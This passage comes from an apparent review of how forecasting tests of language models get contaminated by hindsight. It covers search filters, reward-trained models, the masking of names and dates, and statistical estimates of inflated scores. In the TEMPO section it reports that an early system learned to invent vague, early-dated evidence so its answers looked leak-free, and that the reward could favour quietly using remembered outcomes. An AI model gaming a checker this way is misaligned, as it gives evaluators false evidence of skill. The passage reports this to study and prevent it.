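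3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again with different queries and writes a new forecast.
4. The supervisor checks the new reasons in the same way.
5. The model makes a final forecast from a prompt that contains only the question and the claims that passed.

On questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs, adding date-filtered search to a simple instruction raised Qwen3.5-35B's leaked share (how much of the movement in its forecasts came from leaked claims) from 5.2% to 13.1%. It also improved the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.146. With TimeSPEC, the leaked share was 1.8% and the Brier score was 0.161, so the model kept most of the benefit of searching. The other two models also leaked much less with TimeSPEC than with search alone, with little loss of accuracy.

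Zhang and colleagues then tried three harder tasks with the same Qwen model. For 100 US Supreme Court cases, TimeSPEC halved the leaked share without changing accuracy, presumably because older law and precedent already contain most of what a forecaster needs. For basketball players' salaries, it cut the leaked share from 58.5% to 12.8% and made the estimates more accurate.

The third task was to rank five companies by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic struck. The score runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing averages 0.5. The model scored 0.704 when told the date and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Zhang and colleagues regard the drop as a correction and think an honest analyst could have achieved the lower score before the pandemic. Even 0.613 may be more than such an analyst could have achieved, since they also argue that nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen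 what drove these returns, and the leaked share was still 12.2%.

TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge without removing it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so hindsight can still affect a model's probability even when none of the remaining claims contain leaked knowledge. Suppose the remaining claims about Cuba are that the US Navy is stronger in the Caribbean and that Khrushchev has made threats before. A model could reasonably give 50% or 80% on that evidence, and its memory of the withdrawal could determine which it gives. That memory may also have led it to choose those two facts. An evaluator could test for the first problem by giving the same claims to a model that cannot know the outcome and comparing the probabilities. To test for the second, the evaluator would need to choose the evidence independently.

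### Training a model to respect the date

Training could in principle prevent more leakage than a filter, because it changes how the model selects evidence. Ding and colleagues train smaller models to write critiques like those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which judges whether an answer is permissible for a given cutoff and explains why. This reduced average leakage by 41.89 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 37.79 points in a 14-billion-parameter one. But a model can also lower their measure of leakage for single outcomes by avoiding correct forecasts.

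*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make better-rewarded answers more likely. The model writes 12 answers to each question, each with a list of dated evidence, an argument that cites the evidence, and a prediction. A second model corrects implausible dates, such as one that places a company's annual results before the end of the year they cover. Any item dated after the as-of date then counts as leaked.

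If any of the 12 answers contains a leak, the reward for all of them depends almost entirely on leakage. An answer with n leaked items gets a reward of exp(−0.5n), which is 1 for no leaks, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. Accuracy counts only when all 12 answers are free of leaks. The reward is then the accuracy score, reduced if the answer has little evidence, doesn't cite it or its reasoning is too short. If each answer has a 10% chance of containing a leak, all 12 are clean only 28% of the time (0.9¹²), so a model gains little from accuracy until it has nearly stopped leaking.

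Zhang and Stadie trained two Qwen models on the same three kinds of task. The share of dated evidence that leaked fell from 2.1–12.7% to 0.6–3.7%. Accuracy rose in all six cases except the newer model's stock rankings, which had leaked the most before training.

They also prove a theorem about the training. Let V be the expected number of leaked items in an answer. Under their assumptions, V shrinks on average by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a floor, which is lower for smaller training steps. The main assumptions are:

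- Small changes to the model cause only smooth changes in leakage and accuracy, and the random variation in the training signal is bounded.
- The adjustable part of the model is flexible enough to change the probability of each number of leaks separately.
- While leakage remains above a threshold, at least some minimum share of the questions still trains the model against leaks.
- Wherever leakage remains, the slope towards less of it is steep enough that training cannot get stuck. In symbols, ‖∇V‖² ≥ 2μV for some positive μ (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition).

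The argument depends most on the last assumption, which Zhang and Stadie support mainly by noting that the model is very flexible and that leakage approached zero in all six training runs. Even if every assumption holds, V counts only the leaks that the checker detects, so it would be zero for a model that cited only old evidence but based its forecast on the remembered outcome.

The reward may even encourage this. During training, the model answers questions about past events whose outcomes it may know, and once its evidence looks clean, it gets more reward for being right. It can get that reward by reasoning better from old evidence or by using the outcome without mentioning it. An early version of the system learned a similar shortcut, inventing vague evidence with dates early enough to look clean. Zhang and Stadie added safeguards against thin and uncited evidence, but their measure of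 leakage still treats undated items as clean.

Their strongest evidence of real forecasting skill is a comparison with questions from after both models' cutoffs. For the share rankings, the results were:

| | Qwen3-30B: leaked | Qwen3-30B: score | Qwen3.5-35B: leaked | Qwen3.5-35B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the date | 5.4% | 0.584 | 12.7% | 0.690 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.7% | 0.517 | 1.5% | 0.590 |
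| TEMPO | 2.5% | 0.625 | 2.4% | 0.630 |
| Later questions, told the date | 0.7% | 0.476 | 0.2% | 0.497 |

With TEMPO, both models scored well above their results in the last row, where they could not have known the outcomes and did no better than chance. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the trained models were making genuine predictions from legitimate information. But hidden hindsight would produce the same pattern, since the models could have read about the returns of 2020 but not those of 2026. The last row also shows the models before training, so a fairer check would run the trained models on the later questions. If training taught them to rank companies from old information, they should beat chance there too.

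## Removing names and dates from historical episodes

Evaluators can mask a historical episode by replacing names, dates and other identifying details. This is meant to keep a model from recognizing the episode, whereas instructions and extra training are meant to keep it from using what it knows about the episode. After masking, a model that has read many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis sees only a dispute between Country A and Country B. If masking worked, evaluators could test the strongest current models on any period of history, which they cannot do with recent questions or dated models.

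### Look-ahead bias and distraction

The method comes from finance. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, studied how well GPT-3.5 could judge from a headline whether a company's shares would rise. Their example is a neutral notice that Google will announce its results for the third quarter of 2019 the next day. A model might label the notice bad news because its training data included the poor results, which Glasserman and Lin call look-ahead bias. It might instead label the notice good news because its training data showed that Google generally did well in 2019, which they call distraction.

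They replaced each company's name, and the names of products such as the Xbox, with "Blahblahblah". GPT-3.5 then judged about 311,000 headlines in both versions. An imaginary portfolio bought shares with good news and bet against shares with bad news, with these average daily returns in basis points:

| Headlines | Period | Real names | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Before the model's cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 |
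| Thomson Reuters | Before the model's cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Collected from the web | After the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Masking improved returns in the period when the model could have remembered what happened next. Glasserman and Lin reason that look-ahead bias can only raise returns, and that distraction must therefore have lowered them by more than look-ahead bias raised them. The evidence is fairly weak, since only the difference in the second row is statistically significant at the 5% level.

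The drug company Pfizer's $160 billion deal to buy Allergan suggests how distraction might work. GPT-3.5 rated the news of the deal as good for Allergan when the company's name was masked, but bad when the name was shown. Allergan's shares rose 6% at once, then fell 15% six months later when the deal collapsed. The rating with the name shown may reflect that later fall. If so, hindsight contamination made the forecast worse, a possibility the convex-pull formula leaves out.

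Distraction can also come from a company's reputation before the as-of date, which an analyst at the time could have used. The difference between masked and unmasked results therefore combines the effects of helpful hindsight, misleading hindsight and legitimate background knowledge. These effects can offset each other, so the difference can be close to zero even when each effect is large.

### Models that see through the mask

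Replacing names leaves many clues. Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, give the example of an earnings call (where managers discuss results with investors) by the chip maker AMD. Many models can identify the company without its name because the text mentions a "Financial Analyst Day", 6 May and New York. Together these details point to AMD, though no single one does. Greve and Sablica propose swapping some details with those in similar passages from other companies, so the text might place the analyst day in Texas in late March.

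Engelberg and colleagues developed a more thorough method called entity neutering, in which one model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text until a second model can no longer name the company. According to the abstract of a talk at the University of Chile, models then identified the company no more often than chance in a sample of over 500,000 financial news articles.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied the approach to chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls between 2006 and 2023, with much worse results. GPT-4o named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 66% of calls by large firms, 41% by medium-sized firms and 31% by small ones. For Apple, it gave the right quarter and year 93% of the time. GPT-4o also identified the company, quarter and year of a statement from the furniture company Ethan Allen, which had no names, numbers, places or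 dates but still mentioned delayed shipments, order backlogs and design centres.

The length of the text explains part of the disagreement. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked single headlines, GPT-4o named the company 7.5% of the time even for the largest tenth of firms, compared with 7.0% for always guessing the firm with the most headlines. When they grouped a month's headlines about one company, GPT-4o recognised the seven biggest technology firms 70% of the time.

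How well masking works also depends on the model trying to identify the masked text. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, guess which companies had given masked earnings calls that took place after its knowledge cutoff. It identified 66.88% of the companies when software had only replaced the names and other labels, and 9.04% after entity neutering. Masking that works against a small model on unfamiliar calls may fail against a larger model trained on text about them.

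Some newer models still recognise masked companies. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, dates and price movements from news about large American firms, then asked each model to identify the company from four in the same sector. Commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. An open model, Laya, was right in 32%.

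Masking works much better when there is no story to recognise. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, gave AI trading agents only the prices and trading volumes of Chinese shares, and figures calculated from them. Ten leading models tried to identify the shares and dates in 200 samples. The best model included the right share among five guesses 10.2% of the time, and none identified both the share and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time. Masking would probably work less well for historical crises, which, like earnings calls, have a story to recognise.

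### Recognition and hindsight

A model can recognise a company without knowing how a particular quarter ended for it. In the test with a month's headlines, GPT-4o named 21% of companies when the headlines dated from before its cutoff and 29% when they dated from after it. The 29% comes from only 133 cases, but the model could not have learned the outcomes of those cases. A model that recognises a famous crisis, however, usually also knows how it ended.

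Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for a valid mask. First, a model trained on everything must give the same answer to the masked question as it would if trained only on text from before the as-of date. Second, the model must beat a baseline on the masked questions. If it does not, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks ability or the mask removed too much.

They treat successful recognition as proof that the first condition fails, which seems slightly too strong because a model could recognise a company and still answer as it would have anyway. Recognition is still a good reason for suspicion. Failure to name a firm is only weak reassurance, because the model may still recognise the industry or the months before a financial crisis.

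Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tried rewriting the whole text. GPT-4o reduced each headline to one sentence about its likely effect on the firm, and a second step masked that sentence. A headline about Amazon launching the Kindle in Mexico became a sentence about a firm that could earn more by reaching new consumers. GPT-4o correctly predicted the direction of the seven big technology companies' shares from such sentences 51% to 58% of the time. It still identified Apple 46% of the time, but Nvidia less than 1%.

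This sort of rewriting can also introduce hindsight, because GPT-4o had the real headline when it described the likely effect. If its training data covered a product's failure, it might write a gloomier description. The forecast would then depend on hindsight even if nobody could identify the company from the text.

### What else the mask removes

Masking can also remove information that a forecaster is entitled to use. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 job cuts. This suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but may suggest careful cost control at a profitable technology company. The two announcements look the same after masking.

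They measured this loss separately from hindsight by using 2,488 earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. The model estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company's credit within a year. When the model read the original calls, a one-standard-deviation increase in its estimate was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade. This difference was 4.7 points when software replaced the names and numbers, but 5.8 points when the software left in either the numbers or the names of people and organisations. It was 4.9 points after entity neutering.

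Wu and colleagues also had the model quote the passage behind each judgment. About 41% of the loss occurred because the model relied on different passages after masking, and about 59% because it interpreted the same passages differently. Its judgments of the masked companies were generally more pessimistic.

The downgrades came after the cutoff, so there was almost certainly no hindsight for masking to remove, yet the masked estimates were still worse. Worse estimates after masking are therefore not enough to show that masking removed hindsight. The result contrasts with Glasserman and Lin's finding that masking helped GPT-3.5. Wu and colleagues found a similar loss with news headlines, so the type of text probably does not explain the contrast. Later models may make better use of what they know about a company.

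### SocietyBench

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, mask whole social and political episodes. They chose five: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling on selling or banning TikTok, the threat to remove the computer maker Super Micro from the Nasdaq exchange, and the escalation of American tariffs under Donald Trump. For each one, software builds a timeline from news and social media, and then masks it in four steps:

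1. The software replaces every name using a table made for that event. It matches the longest phrases first.
2. It moves every date by the same random number of days, up to 180 in either direction. The intervals between dates stay the same.
3. Three models try to identify the event and the period. If they recognise only the type of event, the software masks more details or chooses a new date shift, for up to five rounds. Wang and colleagues do not release an event that a model can still name.
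4. A final pass compares the masked timeline with the original and repairs passages that the replacements have garbled.

The tested model reads the timeline up to a certain date, then estimates the probability that various events will occur within given periods and predicts when others will happen. Each episode has 25 such dates, making 125 prediction points in all. Each kind of answer gets a score out of 100. Answering 50% to every probability question scores 50, and always guessing the middle of the possible range of dates scores roughly the same. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 75.0, and the lowest was 63.4.

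The probability score uses the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who answers 70% has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while one who answers 100% has an expected error of 0.30. The models' ranking stayed the same when Wang and colleagues rescored the answers with the Brier score.

### A gain of one point

When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the probability score rose by only 1.0 point on average. They conclude that the models' judgments do not depend on remembering the events. But the models may have recognised the events without the names and dates, in which case restoring those details would have added little information.

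Suppose that recall adds v points when a model knows which event it is reading about, and that the model recognises a share m of the masked material. If names have no other effect, restoring them adds v(1 − m) points. All of these combinations give a gain of one point:

| Share recognised behind the mask | Value of recall | Hindsight left in the masked score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 point | 0 points |
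| 50% | 2 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 10 points | 9 points |

To choose between them, we would need to know how often the tested models recognised the events, which Wang and colleagues do not report. Their panel is only a partial safeguard, because an event can pass after five rounds even if the panel still recognises its type. The type may be enough to identify the event when there have been few like it, such as a government trying to force the sale of a foreign-owned video app.

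The scores are some evidence against large-scale recall. The six models averaged about 67 on the masked probability questions and would average about 68 with the names restored, while perfect recall would score 100. Many questions are about whether something will happen within a short period, and a model may know how a dispute ended without knowing what happened in a particular week. Some outcomes may also have been too recent for the models to learn. The most likely explanation for the small gain is that the models had little to recall. If so, the result doesn't show that masking would work on an episode whose outcome they know well.

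Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models were recalling real dates by rescoring the predicted dates as if the models had used the real calendar. Accuracy fell sharply, which rules out the possibility that the models were simply repeating remembered dates. They could still have remembered intervals, because the date shift leaves those unchanged. For example, Khrushchev announced the withdrawal six days after Kennedy announced the blockade, so a model that recognised the Cuban missile crisis could add six days to the shifted date of Kennedy's announcement.

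### Relabelled and altered histories

Wang and colleagues call their masked episodes "counterfactual social worlds", but the episodes differ from real events only in their labels. Governments make the same decisions they made in reality, and the answer key is the historical record. A counterfactual question changes what happened, for example by having Kennedy order an air strike, so it has no recorded outcome.

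Some SocietyBench questions describe things that never happened, but the models still have to forecast whether they will happen given the real course of events, and the correct answer is no. A high score is therefore evidence of skill at ordinary forecasting, but not that a model can say what would have followed from a different decision.

A mask can also alter a history by accident. Moving AMD's analyst day to Texas probably changes nothing important. Moving Cuba to the other side of the world would disguise the missile crisis better, but the US Navy would then have much more trouble enforcing a blockade. Nobody knows whether the Soviets would have withdrawn in that case, so the real outcome would no longer be a safe answer key. (Evaluators can also change a fact on purpose, to see whether the answer moves.)

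### Masking the Cuban missile crisis

Suppose an evaluator replaces the names in an account of the Cuban missile crisis as of 20 October 1962. Country A has photographed nuclear missile sites that its main rival, Country B, is building on an island near A's coast. Some advisers want an air strike followed by an invasion, and others want a naval blockade. Country A has similar missiles in a country next to B. Anyone who has read about the crisis will recognise it, and so will any current model.

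A date shift of up to 180 days would put the as-of date somewhere between April 1962 and April 1963, which hides very little. Removing the date altogether would hardly help, because the structure of the episode identifies it. The evaluator therefore has to remove parts of the structure, and those are the parts that matter to a strategic forecaster:

| Detail | What it gives away | What a forecaster loses without it |
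|---|---|---|
| The missiles are nuclear | Very few crises have involved nuclear missile sites | The risk that an attack leads to nuclear war |
| They are on an island near Country A | Cuba | A's advantage at sea |
| Country A has missiles next to Country B | Turkey | An obvious trade |
| A's leader backed a failed invasion of the island the year before | The Bay of Pigs | B's reason to expect another invasion |
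| B's leader has set deadlines over a divided city and let them pass | Berlin | Evidence of how he behaves when challenged |

Without names and dates, a question about the Cuban missile crisis becomes whether a state will withdraw dangerous weapons if its rival blocks further deliveries. A model might still guess which crisis is meant, since no similar case is nearly as famous. If it doesn't, it has very little information to reason from.

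The earlier invented example shows how removing a leader's history changes a conditional forecast. An irresolute adversary withdraws with probability 0.9 under a blockade and 0.5 under an air strike, and a resolute one with probability 0.1 under either. Suppose the adversary's record justifies an 80% chance that he is irresolute, and that a forecaster without it can justify only 50%. With the record, the chance of a withdrawal is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 under a blockade and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 under a strike. Without it, the chances are 0.50 and 0.30.

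Removing the record therefore cuts the blockade's advantage from 32 points to 20. It also worsens the Brier score from 0.07 to 0.25, because the Soviets did withdraw. Neither forecast contained hindsight, but an evaluator might take the worse score as a sign that the mask had removed it.

The evaluator could instead summarise the record, for example by writing that B's leader usually backs down. But whoever writes the summary probably knows how the crisis ended. The students in Fischhoff's study judged the same facts more or less relevant depending on which ending they had read, and an editor, human or AI, could do the same. Including every earlier dispute mentioned in the advisers' papers would be safer, though it would make the crisis easier to recognise.

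Masking probably suits obscure crises better than famous ones. GPT-4o recognised the calls of small firms less than half as often as those of large ones, and a model's training data is also likely to contain less about how an obscure crisis ended.

### What a masked test should report

Some masked tests leave out even the basic comparison. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) presents a trading system that works with masked shares, and its list of limitations includes the lack of any comparison between masked and real names. A masked test of strategic reasoning should report at least the following:

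- How often each tested model recognises each episode from the exact text used in the test. The evaluator should ask for free guesses and also offer a choice of similar episodes, as Dehkordi and colleagues did with companies. For Cuba, the alternatives could include the Berlin crisis of 1961. The evaluator also needs to know how often the model picks Cuba when the text describes something else.
- The results with and without the mask, for each episode and each option. An average can hide a large effect on one famous crisis. The mask may also change the forecast for a blockade much more than the forecast for an air strike.
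- The same comparison for events after the model's cutoff, where any loss must come from missing information. If masking worsens the Brier score by 0.06 on old events and 0.04 on new ones, removing hindsight may account for about 0.02. This assumes that the mask removes equally useful information from both groups.
- Whether the masked forecasts beat a simple baseline, such as how often similar crises end in a withdrawal.
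- What the mask changed, and whether the person or model that made the changes knew the outcome.

Dropping every episode that a model recognises and scoring the rest may not remove all contamination. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that memories can influence answers even when a recognition test doesn't detect them. The remaining episodes would also be mostly obscure ones, which may be easier or harder to forecast than famous crises.

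The air strike has no outcome to compare the masked and unmasked forecasts with. Wu and colleagues offer a measure that does not need one. They put the forecasts from the original text, R, and from the masked text, A, on a common scale and calculate the gap |A/ρ − R|, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of forecasts. In their data, the masked forecasts predicted downgrades less well where this gap was larger. An evaluator could calculate the gap over many crises, for both the options leaders chose and those they rejected. With a current model, though, a large gap for Cuba could mean either that the mask removed useful information or that the unmasked forecast contained hindsight. A capable dated model could distinguish these explanations, because its unmasked forecast would contain no hindsight.

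## Estimating how much of a score comes from hindsight

None of the remedies so far reliably removes what a current model knows about a past episode. An evaluator could instead accept that the score is contaminated, estimate how much of it comes from hindsight, and correct for that amount. This is difficult because nobody can observe how well the same model would have done without hindsight.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

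The usual check for contamination, whether a model scores worse on questions that resolved after its cutoff, cannot separate hindsight from the effect of a question's recency. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions whose outcomes the models could not have learned in training. Four of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) still did better on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061, and so failed the check. The questions came from ForecastBench, which also records what human forecasters expected at the time.

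The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed with a gap of 0.017, apparently because its cutoff was so recent that its questions covered only about five months. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to questions from those months, GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008 and no model's gap was significant, so the check had mostly measured the length of the period covered.

A contaminated model can also show no drop in performance after its training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) reports this result for questions that a language model wrote from papers that were demonstrably in the training data. Whether performance fell depended heavily on how the questions were constructed. Zhang and Stadie suggest that rewriting a question makes it harder for the model to use what it memorised.

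### Why more questions do not help

Zhang and Stadie's proof that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate hindsight from recency starts with two quantities. Let m be the model's average Brier score on questions of a given difficulty that resolved a given time before or after the cutoff. Let m₀ be the score it would have had on the same questions using only legitimate information. The inflation, B, is the average improvement due to hindsight on questions from before the cutoff:

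B = E(m₀ − m | before the cutoff)

They assume only that hindsight does not worsen the average score before the cutoff and has no effect after it. B can then lie anywhere in this range:

[0, E(1 − m | before the cutoff)]

The proof relies on the fact that a Brier score cannot exceed 1. The honest score before the cutoff could have been m₀ = m + t(1 − m) for any t between 0 and 1. At t = 0, hindsight contributed nothing, while at t = 1, the model without hindsight would have been completely confident and wrong on every question. Every value of t is consistent with the same forecasts and outcomes, because the evaluator observes only m. More questions give a more precise estimate of m but no information about t.

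If a model averages 0.15 on old questions, B could be anything from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is far-fetched. An evaluator might reasonably assume that the model without hindsight would do no worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, so B would be at most 0.10. Even that limit, which depends on an outside assumption, is about eight times the 0.012 gap between the best two agents in the test by Liptay and colleagues.

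### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

One such assumption is that a model's honest ability changes gradually with time. Its background knowledge of the week before its cutoff should be about as good as its knowledge of the week after, but it can have read outcomes only from before. If its average error rises suddenly at the cutoff, the size of the jump measures hindsight there. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. In symbols, the jump is

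J = (m just after the cutoff) − (m just before it)

The honest score is the same on both sides, so it cancels.

The method needs an accurate cutoff date, which developers do not always provide. It can also miss hindsight, because two things can make the jump smaller. The training data may contain little about an event that ended days before the cutoff, either because websites had published little about it or because the developer did not collect what they published. Polls in the training data may also have made the result of an election just after the cutoff easy to predict.

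J also applies only near the cutoff. To estimate B for all the older questions, an evaluator has to fit a curve to the model's scores after the cutoff and extend it backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this for one version of GPT-4o on coding problems. The estimated correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve and the period they used, so they did not report a corrected score.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

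Another approach, called difference-in-differences, uses a second model whose cutoff precedes all the questions. Suppose that the tested model's training text ends in December 2025 and the control's ends in December 2024. With invented Brier scores, the comparison might look like this:

| | Questions from 2025 | Questions from 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.14 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
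| Clean control | 0.19 | 0.22 | +0.03 |

The control cannot have learned any of the outcomes, so its scores must have worsened by 0.03 for other reasons, such as staler knowledge or harder questions. If the tested model's score without hindsight would have worsened by the same amount, the other 0.03 of its decline comes from hindsight, and its corrected score for 2025 is 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17.

The control can be worse than the tested model overall, because the estimate uses only the change in each model's score between the two periods. It depends on the assumption that, without hindsight, both scores would change equally. A weak control may use so little recent knowledge that its performance barely worsens as that knowledge goes out of date. If the control had scored 0.24 and 0.25, the estimated hindsight would have been 0.05.

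Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this error by replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for Qwen3.5-35B. The estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055, although neither figure differed significantly from zero. They recommend choosing the control before seeing the result and checking that the two models' scores move in parallel on questions that neither could have memorised. That check cannot show what the tested model would have scored without hindsight on questions from before its cutoff.

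### Paraphrase probes

Zhang and Stadie's third method can detect some hindsight but cannot measure it. The evaluator asks each question in several wordings, averages the model's forecasts, and tests whether those averages predict the model's errors. If a forecaster is honest and well calibrated, its average forecasts should not predict its errors, because events to which it gives a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time.

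Partial recall makes a model look underconfident. Suppose that, without hindsight, a model would forecast 50% for every event, and that half the events happen. If hindsight moves each forecast halfway towards the outcome, the model gives 75% to the events that happen and 25% to the rest. Its forecasts are all too close to 50%, so the covariance between forecast and error (outcome minus forecast) is positive, here 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

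A model with full recall makes no errors, so the covariance is zero, as it is for an honest forecaster. Ordinary overconfidence creates the opposite pattern and can hide the signal, so evaluators first have to correct the model's confidence using questions it cannot have memorised. When Zhang and Stadie tried the probe on Qwen3.5, the result was significant with one correction method but not with another. They treated the evidence as only suggestive, following a rule they had set in advance.

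### Tests with planted hindsight

Zhang and Stadie could check their methods on the twin models described earlier because they had added the hindsight themselves. They set an artificial cutoff in April 2026. The twin trained on the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at that date, while the twin trained on the same documents without the outcomes showed a jump of 0.012, which was not significant. The contaminated twin showed no significant jump at a date 120 days earlier.

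The method found the contamination in the right place but overestimated it. The actual inflation averaged only 0.024 per question. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the outcomes in the planted documents were "no", which made the contaminated twin more likely to answer "no" to any question. This did little harm before the cutoff, where fewer than a fifth of the correct answers were "yes", but it made the twin's later forecasts worse. A jump can therefore be good evidence of contamination, but its size may not be the right amount to subtract from the score.

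These tests used extra training on a finished model. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers trained from scratch on text containing known numbers of copies of test questions. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21, and 256 by 40. These results support the idea that more exposure inflates scores more, but Hubble's questions have no dates, so they cannot be used to test whether the methods separate hindsight from recency.

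### Results for leading models

For five models, Zhang and Stadie compared questions from before and after July 2025, with GPT-5 as the control. The last column gives the smallest effect that each test would detect 80% of the time:

| Model | Simple gap | Estimate after comparison with GPT-5 | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.060 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
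| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the adjusted estimates is significantly above zero. This is only weak evidence that hindsight is absent, because an effect of 0.03 would be enough to reorder a ranking of models, and all five tests would probably miss it. The Qwen result is even weaker evidence because its developer gives the cutoff only as 2026. The model may therefore have been trained on outcomes from before and after July 2025, and the comparison would miss any hindsight that raised scores equally in both periods.

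A separate search at the stated cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also found no significant jumps. The control models in that search had cutoffs in January 2026, so they could have memorised many of the same outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie then found a better reference for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, submitted before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 at the model's December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124. Only 60 questions came before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it, and the same kind of analysis produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no cutoff existed. The result is still fairly convincing evidence of contamination, because even the bottom of the interval is above 0.048. The size of the effect is less certain, because the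 jump in the twin experiment was about twice the true inflation.

The method also worked on coding problems, where other evidence of contamination already existed. The share of problems that GPT-4o solved fell by 9 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, relative to newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at the other dates tested, although the evidence for Claude became borderline after adjusting for difficulty.

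### Asking the model what it recalls

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measure recall directly in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They give Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, but no news, and ask whether the company's shares went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The recall score is the total probability it assigns to "up" and "down".

In July 2020, for example, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. Given only the company's name and that date, Llama assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Its recall score averaged 0.41 for dates from 2012 to 2023 and stayed below 0.0001 for dates in 2024, which came after its training cutoff.

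The model may recall an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test for this, Gao and colleagues also had Llama read 91,357 headlines and judge whether each was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's shares. They then fitted this equation, along with adjustments for each company and date:

next-day return = β₁ × judgment + β₂ × recall + β₃ × (judgment × recall)

A positive β₃ means that the model's judgments predict returns better where its recall is stronger. The estimate was 0.162 and highly significant. Compared with a neutral judgment, a good one was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher where recall was zero and 0.30 points higher where it was complete. A similar test, in which Llama predicted companies' investment spending from their earnings calls, gave a weaker but still significant result.

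Gao and colleagues regard this as evidence that hindsight entered the forecasts, but differences in the size of the news could also explain it. Llama's judgment of a good headline is +1 whether the news should raise the price by 0.1% or 10%. Big stories move prices more, and they are also the ones a model is most likely to remember. Judgments could therefore predict larger returns on well-remembered days even if the model never used its memory. The mathematical argument for the test assumes that recall is unrelated to how far the legitimate information should move the forecast, which seems doubtful here.

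The check on later data does not rule this out. Gao and colleagues found no significant β₃ for 2024, but recall was then nearly zero for every company, so there was almost no variation from which to estimate β₃. A more informative test would be to give each company its average recall score from before the cutoff and see whether the pattern persisted. If it did, fame or the size of the news would be a better explanation than memory.

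The earnings-call data also show that the query sometimes picks up reasonable guesses rather than recall. After the cutoff, when Llama could not have been recalling anything, the slight lean that remained in its "up" and "down" probabilities still predicted investment spending significantly.

The test can also miss severe contamination. In the model that Gao and colleagues use, a forecast equals the honest forecast plus γ × L × the surprise in the outcome. L is the strength of recall, and γ is how much of it the model uses. If honest forecasts and surprises vary equally, then for each one-point rise in the forecast, the outcome rises on average by

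(1 + γL) / (1 + γ²L²)

With γ = 0.5, this slope rises from 1 at no recall to 1.2 at full recall, and the test detects the difference. With γ = 1, it rises to 1.2 at half recall but returns to 1 at full recall, because the forecast then equals the outcome. A model that recalled each outcome either perfectly or not at all, and used everything it recalled, would therefore pass the test.

### Membership inference

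Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts the text's words. Evaluators might hope to use it to discard individual contaminated forecasts. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven small models, 50 large American companies and 42,800 short prompts about the companies' shares on dates from 2019 to 2024.

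Roy and colleagues found that five membership tests, meant to identify which models had a given date in their training period, were picking up general differences between models instead. Some models predict almost any text better than others do, and those models generally had later cutoffs. Before the scores were adjusted for this, the best test had an accuracy of 0.99, where 1 means ranking every model whose training period included the date above the others and 0.5 is guessing. After adjusting for each model's usual scores, accuracy fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

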